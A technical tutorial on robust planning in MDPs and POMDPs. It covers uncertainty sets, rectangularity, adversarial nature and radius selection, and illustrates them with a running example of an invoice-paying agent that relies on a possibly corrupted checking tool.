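# Designing robust policies for MDPs and POMDPs with uncertain observations and transitions, and for LLM agents that rely on untrusted tool outputs

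## Decision models and the errors a designer must plan for

Robust decision-making is the part of planning theory concerned with how to act well when the model behind a decision may be wrong. A designer estimates how a system behaves, computes the best policy for that estimate, and then runs the policy in a world that differs from the estimate by an unknown amount. This problem arises in medical treatment planning, vehicle routing, robotics, and software agents that act on what other programs report. Nearly all of the theory builds on the Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the system's state, and the partially observable Markov decision process, in which it sees only evidence about that state.

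### When the agent sees the state

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition model P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a, s′) for each transition. The Markov assumption is that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that maps what the agent has seen so far to an action, or to a distribution over actions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) scores a policy by its discounted return, the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the process stops after any given step.

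The value function V(s) gives the return that the agent can expect from state s onward. Under the best policy it satisfies the Bellman equation: the value of a state equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over next states, for whichever action makes that sum largest. Since V appears on both sides, the equation does not hand over the answer directly. Value iteration gets there by repetition. Start from any guess V₀ (zero everywhere will do), put it into the right-hand side, take the result as the new guess, and go round again:

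Vₙ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ Vₙ(s′) ]

When the guess stops changing, it satisfies the Bellman equation, and choosing the maximizing action in each state gives an optimal policy. The guesses must converge because averaging over next states and taking the best action cannot widen the gap between two guesses, and discounting multiplies that gap by γ. At γ = 0.9, 44 rounds cut the initial error by a factor of 100; at γ = 0.99, the same reduction takes 459 rounds. The resulting policy depends only on the current state, yet Grand-Clément proves that no policy with access to the full history does better from any starting state. These results assume that P is known.

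### When the state is hidden

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds a set of observations and an observation model O(o | s′, a), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. The agent no longer knows the current state and has only its history, the sequence of its past actions and observations, which grows without limit.

The standard remedy is to compress the history into a belief, a probability distribution b over the hidden states. *Speeding Up the Convergence of Value Iteration* (2011) traces this idea to Karl Johan Åström's work of 1965. After each action and observation the agent updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

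b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / (probability of observing o)

The sum gives the probability of each new state before the observation, O multiplies it by the likelihood of the observation in that state, and the denominator makes the resulting probabilities add up to one.

A POMDP is an MDP over beliefs, so the Bellman equation still applies. The agent can compute its own belief even though it cannot see the state. The next belief depends only on the current belief, the action and the observation, and the current belief and action determine the probability of each observation. *Region-Based Incremental Pruning for POMDPs* (2012) defines the reward for acting under a belief as the average of the state rewards, weighted by that belief.

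The translation is more useful conceptually than practically. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that it brings no computational advantage, and there are infinitely many beliefs even when there are only two states. For a finite number of steps, the value function over beliefs consists of finitely many flat pieces and bends only upward, so a computer can store it exactly. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) credits this result to Sondik. For unlimited horizons, *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) points out that computing an optimal policy is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case.

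*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* states that the belief can be computed for a system with known parameters. An agent with the wrong P or O can still apply Bayes' rule, but the result won't be the correct probability of the state.

### An agent that pays invoices

A small example will serve throughout. An agent receives invoices, of which 70% are genuine and 30% fraudulent. It cannot see which is which, but a checking tool reports on each one. The tool returns "genuine" for a genuine invoice with probability 0.9 and for a fraudulent invoice with probability 0.2. Paying a genuine invoice yields +10, paying a fraudulent one yields −40, and escalating to a person yields −1 either way. (The agent might well be a large language model that calls the tool, but nothing yet depends on that.) Out of 100 invoices, the expected counts are:

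| | Tool returns "genuine" | Tool returns "fraudulent" |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine invoice | 63 | 7 |
| Fraudulent invoice | 6 | 24 |

Before the check, the agent's belief that an invoice is genuine is 0.7. Paying would be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, compared with −1 for escalating, so without the tool the agent should escalate every invoice. After a "genuine" report, the belief rises to 0.63/0.69 = 0.913, and paying is worth about 5.65. After a "fraudulent" report, it drops to 0.07/0.31 = 0.226, and paying would lose almost 29. At belief b, paying is worth 50b − 40, which exceeds the value of escalating when b is above 0.78. The value function over beliefs is therefore flat at −1 up to 0.78, then rises linearly with slope 50.

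The best policy under this model is to pay if the tool returns "genuine" and escalate otherwise. It earns 0.69 × 5.65 − 0.31 × 1 = 3.59 per invoice, while always escalating earns −1. These figures are nominal, meaning that they treat the single best-estimate model as exact.

### Randomness and ignorance

Nobody knows whether the next invoice is fraudulent, and the agent will sometimes pay one that is. Expected values account for this randomness within a known model. But the calculation doesn't allow for the possibility that 0.2 is the wrong figure for the tool's failure rate on fraudulent invoices.

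The literature has several names for this distinction. Badings and colleagues use "aleatoric" for the inherent variability of a process and "epistemic" for a lack of knowledge that more data could reduce. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) gives "internal" and "parametric" as the corresponding terms for MDPs. Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* (2002) follows decision analysis and reserves "uncertainty" for random quantities with known probabilities, calling unknown probabilities "ambiguity". This can confuse readers who know the later papers, where an "uncertainty set" is a set of models and so concerns what Iyengar calls ambiguity.

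A practical way to distinguish the two uncertainties is to ask whether more data would reduce them. Running the tool on several thousand invoices already known to be fraudulent would give a fairly accurate estimate of the 0.2, but it would not help the agent determine whether the next invoice is a fraud. Over a year of payments, bad luck with individual invoices evens out, whereas an error in the 0.2 affects every invoice the agent handles.

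### Three errors

If the transition probabilities are wrong, the system moves differently from the forecast, and small errors can compound over many steps. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a two-state chain. The process earns a reward of 1 per step in its starting state, where it stays with probability x. Otherwise it moves permanently to an end state where the reward is zero. Its value is 1/(1 − γx), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the value is 16.8 if x is 0.95 and 50.3 if x is 0.99, so an error of four percentage points in x changes the value by a factor of about three. In the invoice example, the share of fraud serves as the transition model because it determines what kind of invoice arrives next. If that share doubles to 0.6, the nominal policy earns −1.72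 per invoice, which is worse than escalating every invoice.

A wrong observation model distorts the agent's belief about the state without changing the system itself. Suppose fraudsters in general have moved to a new style of invoice, and the tool now passes 80% of frauds instead of 20%. After a "genuine" report, the agent still computes a belief of 0.913 that the invoice is genuine. The correct figure is 0.63/0.87 = 0.724, below the 0.78 at which paying makes sense, and the policy now loses 3.43 per invoice. The error also carries forward, because the agent starts the next step from its mistaken belief. An agent that sees the state directly avoids this problem, even if its forecasts are poor. Badings and colleagues describe a robot that takes every noisy sensor reading as correct and eventually makes a disastrous decision, and they offer Bayesian updating as a better approach. It is better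 only if the formula uses roughly the right noise level.

Observations chosen by an adversary are harder to model because no fixed error rate describes them. Under the nominal model, the tool is wrong on 13 invoices in 100, flagging 7 genuine ones and passing 6 frauds. If someone who knows which invoices are fraudulent arranges for all 13 errors to fall on frauds, the tool's overall accuracy is still 87%, so an audit of accuracy alone would not detect the change. The policy's value, however, drops from 3.59 to 1.63, since a passed fraud costs 40 − 1 = 39 more than escalating it would have, while a flagged genuine invoice costs only 11 in lost profit and fees. More data does not remove this uncertainty, because past tests measure what the adversary did then, and the adversary can respond to whatever policy the designer adopts.

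### The worst case and the average

The robust approach replaces the single model with an uncertainty set U, containing every model that the designer treats as possible. It scores each policy by its expected return under the worst model in U, the policy's robust value, and picks the policy with the highest score:

maximize over policies π the quantity min { E[G | π, M] : M in U }

Here G is the discounted return and M a model. It is common to picture this as a game in which the designer picks a policy and an imagined opponent, nature, then picks the model that hurts it most. Nature need not correspond to anyone. The device buys a guarantee: if the true model lies anywhere in U, the policy's expected return is at least its robust value. (Whether nature picks one model for good or a new one at every step, and whether its picks in different states may depend on each other, turns out to matter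 greatly for computation.)

An alternative to the max-min objective is to assign probabilities to the models and maximize the average return, which can lead to a very different policy. Suppose the designer of the invoice agent assigns probability 0.9 to a model in which the tool passes 20% of frauds and 0.1 to one in which it passes 80%. Following the tool earns 3.59 under the first model and −3.43 under the second, an average of 2.89, so it maximizes the average return. Under the max-min objective only the −3.43 counts, so escalating every invoice for −1 is better. Using the tool's reports differently doesn't improve on this, because under the 80% model paying isn't worthwhile after either report. The policy that maximizes the average would switch to escalating every invoice only when the probability of the 80% model reached about 0.65, while the robust policy does so whenever that model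 is in the set, however small its probability.

Averaging over returns also differs from planning with an average model. In the two-state chain above, suppose x is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and keep γ = 0.99. The average model, with x = 0.5, has a value of 1.98, but the average of the values is 4.65 because the chain lasts a very long time in the few models with x near 1. The worst-case value is 1.

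Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, object to the Bayesian approach because it needs the whole prior distribution over transition matrices, which designers rarely have. Their objection seems right. The Bayesian approach also calls for caution when one agent depends on one tool, because a bad tool is bad for every invoice and good tools elsewhere don't make up the loss. But a max-min policy is only as sensible as the most extreme models in its uncertainty set. Adding one far-fetched model may make a profitable agent forward its invoices to people instead, which is expensive.

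Some objectives fall between the average and the worst case. Percentile optimization, for example, maximizes the return that the policy reaches with a chosen probability over the models. Benyamine and colleagues unify these objectives by treating the model as random and applying a risk measure to the return. The mean gives averaging, the lowest possible value gives the robust objective, and a quantile gives percentile optimization. Under mild technical conditions, they find that the only risk measures based solely on the distribution of returns that permit dynamic programming, the step-by-step method behind value iteration, are the worst case, the best case and the average. Percentile optimization is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general), and so is optimizing the average when one unknown model stays in force throughout. Robust MDPs remain tractable if nature's choices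 in different states are independent, which is part of the appeal of the worst case.

The average objective is related to hidden states. Badings and colleagues explain that a designer can turn a finite list of candidate models into a single POMDP by adding the identity of the true model to the hidden state. With a prior over the list, the unknown model becomes a random variable in this POMDP, and the agent learns which model it faces as observations come in. The robust objective is for designers who cannot supply the prior or do not trust it.

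### Where the field began

Grand-Clément dates robust MDPs to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave, who let the transition probabilities range over a given set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) traces their development through interval models, in which each probability lies between a lower and an upper bound. These models appeared in formal verification as interval Markov chains and in AI as bounded-parameter MDPs, which Givan, Leach and Dean introduced in 1997. Iyengar complained that Satia and Lave and their successors did not explain how to construct the set of transition probabilities, and that solving the resulting problem took at least ten times as much computation as solving an ordinary MDP. Nilim and El Ghaoui added that intervals can represent statistical error very poorly and so lead to overly cautious policies.

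Iyengar (2005), in *Mathematics of Operations Research*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, gave the field its present form. They worked independently, and both had circulated earlier versions. Both built uncertainty sets from the statistics of the data and showed that a robust version of the Bellman recursion takes only slightly more computation than the ordinary one. In his technical report, Iyengar credits Nilim and El Ghaoui with the efficient algorithms but says their 2002 report had not shown that the recursion yields the robust value. He says the proof needed rectangularity, the assumption that nature's choice at one state and action does not limit its choices elsewhere.

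## Specifying what may vary and who chooses it

Before computing anything, the designer has to specify the rules of the game between the agent and nature. In one round, as Suilen and colleagues describe it, the agent picks an action in its current state, nature picks transition probabilities from the uncertainty set, and the next state is sampled from those probabilities. Nature knows the agent's policy from the start.

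Two models with the same range for every probability can have very different robust values. The designer must also specify whether nature's choices constrain one another, whether nature can change them during a run, and what it observes before choosing.

### Which probabilities vary

Suilen and colleagues give every transition probability its own variable, and the uncertainty set contains every assignment of values to these variables that satisfies the designer's constraints. A probability that the designer knows gets a single permitted value. In the invoice example, three probabilities could vary: the share of fraud and the rates at which the tool passes genuine and fraudulent invoices. A company with years of audited invoices but a newly bought tool might fix the share of fraud at 0.3 and let the two pass rates vary. Rewards can vary too, but Grand-Clément considers uncertain rewards somewhat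 easier to handle and concentrates on transitions.

Deciding which transitions are impossible needs as much thought as setting probability ranges for the rest. Algorithms for robust MDPs often assume that a transition with probability zero in one model has probability zero in every model in the set. This assumption matters most for goals such as reaching a target state. If the designer leaves out the event "the tool returns nothing", widening the other ranges won't make it possible.

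### Whether they vary independently

Suilen and colleagues illustrate independence with a small MDP. In state 0 the agent chooses between actions a and b. Action a leads to state 1 with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent in state 0. Action b leads to state 1 with probability q and otherwise to state 2. State 2 has only one action, which returns the agent to state 0 with probability r and otherwise keeps it where it is. They then define three uncertainty sets:

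| Set | p | q | r | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U₁ | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 | (s,a)-rectangular |
| U₂ | 0.1 to 0.4 | 2p | 0.1 to 0.9 | s-rectangular |
| U₃ | 0.1 to 0.4 | 2p | p | non-rectangular |

An uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular if it is the product of separate sets, one for each state-action pair. In U₁, for example, nature chooses p independently of q and r. An s-rectangular set is the product of one set per state, so it may link actions in the same state but not in different states. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is also s-rectangular. U₂ has a link within a state, because p fixes q and both belong to state 0. In U₃, p also fixes r, which belongs to state 2, so U₃ is not s-rectangular.

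Grand-Clément's practical test for s-rectangularity is to combine any two models in the set, using the first model's probabilities in some states and the second's in the rest, and check whether the result is still in the set. U₃ fails this test because combining state 0 from the model with p = 0.1 and state 2 from the model with p = 0.4 gives p = 0.1 and r = 0.4, which breaks the rule that r equals p.

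Iyengar used "rectangularity" to also mean independence over time, so that nature's choice at one step does not limit its later choices. Wang, Si and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* that later authors use the word for limits on the structure of the set and leave independence over time to a separate rule.

### Whether nature commits

Under static uncertainty, nature picks one model for the whole run, so the agent faces the same probabilities each time it takes the same action in the same state. Under dynamic uncertainty, nature may choose a new model at every step. The distinction only matters if a run can visit a state-action pair more than once. The agent's worst-case value is never higher under dynamic uncertainty than under static uncertainty, because nature can still choose the same model at every step.

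Static uncertainty is usually the better description of estimation error. The tool has a true pass rate that the designer hasn't measured exactly, and that rate doesn't change adversarially in response to the agent. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024) argue in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* that most practical cases are static, such as a flight controller that must cope with aircraft of different masses. Yet most algorithms assume dynamic uncertainty.

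This mismatch often does no harm, because Iyengar showed that in an (s,a)-rectangular MDP, a stationary policy, meaning one that depends only on the current state, has the same robust value under static and dynamic uncertainty. Once the agent's stationary policy is fixed, nature faces an ordinary MDP with the same states, where its actions are the permitted transition probabilities and its reward is the agent's loss. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so nature gains nothing by choosing differently when a state is revisited.

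Iyengar warned that although a dynamic nature gains nothing by varying its choices against a stationary agent, an agent that faces a committed nature may do better by remembering the past. Grand-Clément gives an example in which the agent starts at a fork with two actions. One action leads to a good state with a reward of 1, the other leads to a bad state with a reward of 0, and the process returns to the fork from either state. The uncertainty set contains two models, which differ in which action leads to the good state.

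With a discount factor of 0.9, the best stationary policy chooses between the two actions by coin flip at every visit and has a robust value of 2.37. An agent with memory can flip a coin on the first visit, see which state follows, and take the right action from then on, which raises the robust value to 4.29. If nature can switch between the two models from visit to visit, memory doesn't help and the value returns to 2.37. Memory also doesn't help if nature must keep the same model but can choose any mixture of the two. Nature then chooses the even mixture, under which both actions lead to the good state half the time and the agent has nothing to learn.

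This example is consistent with Iyengar's result because its best policy isn't stationary and its set isn't (s,a)-rectangular, since a single fact decides where both actions lead. For (s,a)-rectangular sets, Wang and colleagues prove that the same Bellman equation gives the value whether the agent and nature each use the full history, the current state and time, or the current state alone. Iyengar's warning therefore matters for other kinds of set. Wang and colleagues tabulate 36 combinations of rules, and the Bellman equation fails in five. In all five, the agent can use information about the past or the current time that nature cannot. They trace the failures to the agent's ability to learn about its opponent.

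All of this assumes the agent sees the state. When the state is hidden, static and dynamic values can differ even for (s,a)-rectangular sets.

### Whether nature sees the action

In a second example from Suilen and colleagues, the agent again chooses between a and b. Action a leads to state 1 with probability x and to state 2 otherwise. Action b leads to state 2 with probability x and to state 1 otherwise. Nature picks x between 0.1 and 0.9, and the same x applies to both actions. Suppose state 1 is worth 50 and state 2 is worth 100. These values reproduce the figures in the survey.

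If nature sees the action before choosing x, it sets x to 0.9 after a and to 0.1 after b. Either way, the agent reaches the poor state with probability 0.9, and the expected reward is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 55. The rule that both actions share one x does not constrain nature here, because nature can choose x to suit the action it has just seen.

If nature has to choose x without seeing the action, it can't minimize the payoffs of both a and b, because they share the same x. Raising x lowers the payoff of a but raises that of b. Nature's safest choice is x = 0.5, which gives the agent 75 whichever action it takes.

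The agent has to randomize to guarantee the 75. Nature knows the policy even when it can't see the action, so if the agent always plays a, nature sets x to 0.9 and again limits the reward to 55. If the agent chooses its action by a coin flip, every x gives 75. An agent restricted to fixed choices in each state therefore gains nothing from hiding its action from nature, and its designer may as well use an (s,a)-rectangular set. Restricting agents to fixed choices is common in practice. Grand-Clément points out that it may be hard to explain to practitioners, such as those in healthcare, why part of a decision should depend on a random number generator.

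The invoice agent faces the same issue if it has two identical checking tools and calls one of them for each invoice. Suppose a fraudster can corrupt one tool at a time, making it pass 80% of frauds instead of 20%. If the fraudster sees which tool the agent is about to call, following the tool's report is worth −3.43 per invoice, so the agent should instead escalate every invoice, which is worth −1. If the fraudster must guess and the agent picks a tool at random, the average pass rate for frauds is 50%. Following the report is then worth 0.08, so the tools are still useful even though the fraudster has the same power to corrupt them.

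The game has alternating moves if nature sees the agent's action before choosing, and simultaneous moves otherwise. Suilen and colleagues observe that simultaneous moves are often an unstated assumption in papers on s-rectangular sets. A designer who takes an algorithm from such a paper should check which order of moves it is built for, especially if a real opponent will be answering the agent's requests.

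### What independence costs

Independence keeps robust MDPs tractable, but it also lets nature combine errors that could not occur together. Suppose one server runs both the fraud check and the payments, and a fault that makes the check pass every invoice also stops the payments. In a rectangular model, nature can still break the check while keeping the payments running, which would cost the agent 5 per invoice.

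This kind of pessimism can change the policy. Suppose the designer doesn't know how strict the checking tool's threshold is. On a strict setting the tool passes 75% of genuine invoices and 10% of frauds, and on a lenient setting it passes 98% and 50%. Following the tool's reports is worth about 3.6 per invoice on the strict setting and about 0.7 on the lenient one, so the robust value is about 0.7 and the agent should use the tool. If the designer instead gives each pass rate an independent range, the worst case combines the strict rate for genuine invoices (75%) with the lenient rate for frauds (50%), even though no threshold setting produces both. Following the tool is then worth −1.08, and the robust policy is to escalate every invoice.

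The number of false combinations grows quickly with the number of state-action pairs. With three candidate models and ten state-action pairs, an (s,a)-rectangular set built from the same probabilities can contain 3¹⁰ = 59,049 models. Zouitine and colleagues prove that expanding a finite list of models this way can lower the robust value but never raise it.

Rectangularity leaves the worst-case value unchanged when nature, free to choose separately in each state, would still make the same choice everywhere. For example, if a fault makes every call less reliable and every unreliable call hurts the agent, nature picks the worst level of the fault in every state, with or without independence. Rectangularity lowers the worst-case value when a shared parameter setting that hurts the agent in one state helps it in another. A designer should therefore look for such conflicts before giving up rectangularity.

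When the link between states is kept, the best choice in one state can depend on how likely the agent was to start in another, which never happens in an ordinary MDP. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one parameter governs the transitions out of two states, and the worst case for the agent is a high value in one state and a low value in the other. If the agent is certain to start in the second state, its best policy there is to take one particular action every time. If it is equally likely to start in either state, its best policy in the second state is to flip a coin.

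### Lists of models and shared factors

One way to keep errors consistent is to write down a finite list of complete models. Suilen and colleagues call such a list a multi-environment MDP, in which several MDPs share the same states, actions and rewards but have different transition probabilities. Nature picks one MDP at the start and keeps it throughout. Such sets are generally non-rectangular, and the best policy may have to use the full history and randomize, which makes it harder to compute.

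The agent can use the history to infer which model it is in. Take the two models of the checking tool from earlier, one in which it passes 20% of frauds and one in which it passes 80%, and suppose that nature commits. The robust policy for a single invoice is to escalate. An agent with a long stream of invoices can escalate the first 200 and count how many the tool flags as fraudulent. It should expect 62 flags under the good model and 26 under the bad one, a difference large enough that chance would rarely obscure it. If the count is near 62, the agent starts following the tool and earns 3.59 per invoice from then on. Otherwise it keeps escalating, so the worst case barely changes. A dynamic nature would defeat this plan by switching models after invoice 200.

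A finite list suits causes with a few distinct forms. For causes that vary continuously, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, discuss r-rectangular sets, in which a small number of shared factors drive all the transitions:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σᵢ uᵢ(s, a) · wᵢ(s′)

Each factor wᵢ is a probability distribution over next states, and nature picks each factor from a separate set, independently of the others. The weights uᵢ(s, a) are fixed and non-negative, and they add up to one. For example, a factor might describe how one server behaves, and its weights how much each call relies on that server. If the server degrades, all the calls that rely on it get worse together.

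These sets remain tractable if the reward does not depend on the next state. The transition then affects the agent only through the expected value of the next state, Σᵢ uᵢ(s, a) · (wᵢ · V), where wᵢ · V is the average of the value function V under factor i. Since the weights uᵢ(s, a) are never negative, nature minimizes this sum by minimizing each wᵢ · V, so the same factors are worst for every state and action. If the reward does depend on the next state, the worst factors can differ between state-action pairs, and this argument no longer holds.

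The same reasoning shows why the correlation does so little to reduce pessimism. When one choice of factors is worst everywhere, letting nature choose separately in each state doesn't lower the value any further. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that evaluating a policy over an r-rectangular set gives the same result as evaluating it over the smallest rectangular set that contains it. They also prove that only s-rectangular and (s,a)-rectangular sets work with dynamic programming for all possible rewards. So a designer who wants to avoid the pessimism that comes from assuming independence usually has to give up the Bellman equation too, and use approximations or methods built for a particular set. Shared factors are still a sensible way to represent what the data show about a system, but they won't make the robust value less pessimistic.

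### From causes to modelling choices

Wang and colleagues advise designers to match nature's memory to the real system. If that system is an MDP with the same states as the simulator but different probabilities, a nature that keeps to one model is appropriate. If it also depends on hidden variables that the simulator omits, its behaviour will seem to the agent to depend on the past, and a nature with access to the history can model this. They warn that an adversary that is too weak misses changes the agent will meet, while one that is too strong makes the agent impractically cautious.

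When the cause is unclear, giving nature more freedom is the safe error, because the resulting guarantee still holds for every narrower set of rules. The cost is the sort of needless escalation that the threshold example produced. For the invoice agent, four common causes suggest the following choices:

| Cause | What varies, and how it is linked | Does nature commit? | Does nature see the action? | Model |
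|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed miscalibration | Both pass rates, linked by one threshold | Yes | No | Static list of candidate settings |
| Changing load | Failure rates, with one load level for all calls open to the agent at that moment | No | No | s-rectangular, dynamic |
| Shared outage | Every call to the same server | For as long as the outage lasts | No | Two models, server up and server down; if outages begin or end during a run, the server's condition becomes part of the hidden state |
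| Opponent | Every report the opponent can write or corrupt | No | Yes, if the opponent receives the request before answering | (s,a)-rectangular, dynamic |

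## Setting the size of the uncertainty set

After deciding which probabilities vary and how nature picks them, the designer must decide how far they may vary. In most of the literature, the uncertainty set for a state-action pair contains a nominal distribution P₀, usually the observed frequencies of the next states, and every distribution within some radius of it. The designer chooses the radius and how to measure distance between distributions.

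### Four shapes

| Set | Distributions P it contains | Error it suits | Outcomes never seen in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | Each P(s′) lies between its own lower and upper limit | Probabilities estimated one by one, or ranges supplied by experts | Allowed only if the designer gives them an upper limit above zero |
| L1 ball | The absolute differences between P and P₀ add up to at most d | Sampling error in a whole distribution | Allowed |
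| KL ball | Σ P(s′) ln(P(s′)/P₀(s′)) is at most σ | Known outcomes with the wrong frequencies | Excluded |
| Wasserstein ball | Turning P₀ into P costs at most w, where cost is probability moved times distance moved | Numerical states that may be slightly off | Allowed, and cheapest near outcomes already seen |

Suppose the invoice agent's checking tool never timed out in 100 test calls. An L1 ball of radius 0.31 allows timeouts a probability of up to 0.155, half the radius, because the L1 distance counts moved probability twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives. A KL (Kullback–Leibler) ball allows timeouts no probability, since dividing by P₀ = 0 makes the sum infinite. Swapping P and P₀ in the formula allows timeouts a positive probability, so a designer should check which order a paper uses. Algorithms for interval sets often assume that every model rules out the same transitions,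 but Suilen and colleagues point to methods that don't need this assumption.

A sample of 100 calls is weak evidence for excluding unseen outcomes. A tool that times out on 3% of calls has about a 5% chance of completing 100 calls without a timeout. The Good–Turing estimate approximates the total probability of unseen outcomes as the share of samples whose outcome occurred exactly once. If three of the 100 calls each returned an error message that appeared only once, the next call has about a 3% chance of returning something new.

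The shapes also differ in how they measure changes to rare events. In L1 distance, raising a probability from 0.01 to 0.18 is as large a change as raising one from 0.20 to 0.37. In KL divergence, the change to the rarer event is nearly five times as large (0.37 against 0.08). In χ² divergence, which sums (P − P₀)²/P₀ and also excludes unseen outcomes, it is 16 times as large. KL and χ² balls therefore suit a designer who trusts the data when they show that an event is rare.

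Intervals can be much looser than L1 balls when there are many outcomes. With ten equally likely next states and 100 samples, intervals that jointly hold with 95% confidence extend about 0.17 to either side of each estimate. These intervals let nature shift 0.60 of the probability from good states to bad ones, while the L1 ball with the same confidence allows a shift of 0.22.

Wasserstein balls need a meaningful distance between states. If the state is the amount on an invoice, misreading 10% of €100 invoices as €110 gives a Wasserstein distance of 1, while misreading them as €1,100 gives a distance of 100. The L1 distance is 0.2 in both cases. "Genuine" and "fraudulent" have no natural distance between them, so a Wasserstein ball is of little use for such states. *Simple bounds for the convergence of empirical and occupation measures* (Boissard, 2011) gives finite-sample bounds on the Wasserstein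 distance between a distribution and its observed frequencies, which a designer can use to set the radius. The bounds assume a condition that roughly rules out heavy tails, and invoice amounts may well violate it.

### From sample counts to a radius

For L1 balls, the standard radius comes from a bound by Weissman and colleagues (2003). The L1 distance between the true and observed distributions is twice the largest error in the probability of any group of next states. With k possible next states there are 2ᵏ − 2 groups to consider, leaving out the empty group and the group of all states. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the observed frequency of a given group exceeds its true probability by d/2 or more to exp(−nd²/2), where n is the number of samples. Adding up these chances over all the groups and setting the total equal to the permitted failure probability δ gives

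d = √( (2/n) · ln( (2ᵏ − 2)/δ ) )

For three next states and 95% confidence, the logarithm is ln(6/0.05) = 4.79. The radius is 0.31 with 100 samples and 0.10 with 1,000. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) rounds 2ᵏ − 2 up to 2ᵏ, which raises the radius for 100 samples to 0.32.

This radius covers a single state-action pair. In a problem with 1,000 pairs, up to 50 sets on average could miss their true distributions, and the robust value would no longer be a reliable lower bound. The usual correction divides δ by the number of pairs. With 100 samples per pair, the radius then rises from 0.31 to 0.48. Getting back to 0.31 takes about 244 samples per pair, less than two and a half times as many.

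The number of possible next states increases the radius more, because the formula raises two to that number. A state-action pair with 100 possible next states and 1,000 samples still has a radius of 0.38. The samples needed per pair grow in proportion to the number of next states, so Petrik and Russell estimate that the whole dataset must grow with roughly the square of the number of states.

The invoice agent needs only an upper limit on the rate at which the tool passes fraudulent invoices, since the danger is that this rate is too high. Suppose the company runs the tool on 50 invoices known to be fraudulent and it passes 10. Hoeffding's one-sided bound adds √(ln(1/0.05)/(2 × 50)) = 0.17 to the observed rate of 0.20, so with 95% confidence the true rate is below about 0.37. Following the tool's reports is worth 3.59 per invoice at a rate of 0.20 and about 1.6 at 0.37, still well above the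 −1 for escalating. An exact binomial calculation gives a lower limit of 0.32, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for as much random variation at a rate near 0.2 as at one near 0.5, when there is actually less.

If the 0.9 pass rate for genuine invoices is also an estimate, from 45 passes in 50, the designer has to split the 5% failure probability between two bounds. The worst-case pass rates are then 0.71 for genuine invoices and 0.39 for frauds, and following the tool is worth −0.14. The agent should still use the tool, but the margin over escalating falls from 4.59 to 0.86.

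### Sets that make the agent refuse to act

Following the tool is better than escalating as long as the tool passes fewer than 59% of frauds. If the company had tested only five frauds and the tool had passed one, the observed rate would still be 0.20, but Hoeffding's limit would be 0.75 and the robust policy would escalate every invoice. If the true rate is 0.20, this caution costs 4.59 per invoice. The problem may correct itself here, because reviewers find out which escalated invoices are fraudulent. Once the company knows of ten frauds, two of which the tool passed, the limit falls just below 0.59 and the agent starts paying again. An agent whose safe action reveals nothing about the tool would get no such evidence, so it would keep taking that action.

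Petrik and Russell argue that confidence regions are larger than necessary because they protect every policy and every value function at once, whereas the designer needs protection only for the policy that the agent will run. If the values of the next states were known in advance, the designer could bound their average directly and ignore errors in the distribution that don't affect it. With 100 next states and 1,000 samples, the L1 ball lets nature lower that average by up to 19% of the gap between the best and worst state values, while a Hoeffding bound on the average allows only 3.9%.

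The values depend on the robust policy, which itself depends on the set. Petrik and Russell's method, RSVF, handles this circularity by iterating. It starts with a list containing one guessed value function and builds small sets that are safe for it. It then solves the robust problem, adds the resulting value function to the list and rebuilds the sets to be safe for the whole list. It stops when the current sets are already safe for the latest value function. The guarantee covers only the resulting policy, so the designer can't use the same sets for another policy. The procedure may also never stop, in which case the designer has to use larger sets for some state-action pairs.

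Petrik and Russell show that a much smaller L1 ball is enough if the designer knows how the states rank from best to worst. For 100 states, ten actions and 1,000 samples per state-action pair, the radius falls from 0.40 to 0.17. The guarantee no longer applies if the ranking is wrong.

Bayesian credible sets start from a prior over the transition probabilities, update it with the data and keep the smallest ball around the posterior mean that holds, say, 95% of the posterior probability. For the 10 passes in 50 frauds, a uniform prior gives an upper limit of about 0.31, close to the exact binomial figure. If the designer instead uses an informative prior that treats experience with similar tools as equivalent to another 200 frauds, of which 40 passed, the limit drops to about 0.25. But this tool hasn't been tested on those 200 frauds, and if it is worse than those tools, the limit is too low.

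Petrik and Russell compared these methods on a single transition to five states, using 200 simulated datasets and aiming for a lower limit on the return that fails at most 5% of the time. Limits from concentration bounds and from credible sets never failed, so they were too cautious. RSVF failed 5% of the time, as intended, and gave tighter limits. RSVF also gave tighter limits on two full MDPs (the standard RiverSwim benchmark and a model of population control), but none of the robust methods ever failed there, so even RSVF was more cautious than the 5% target required.

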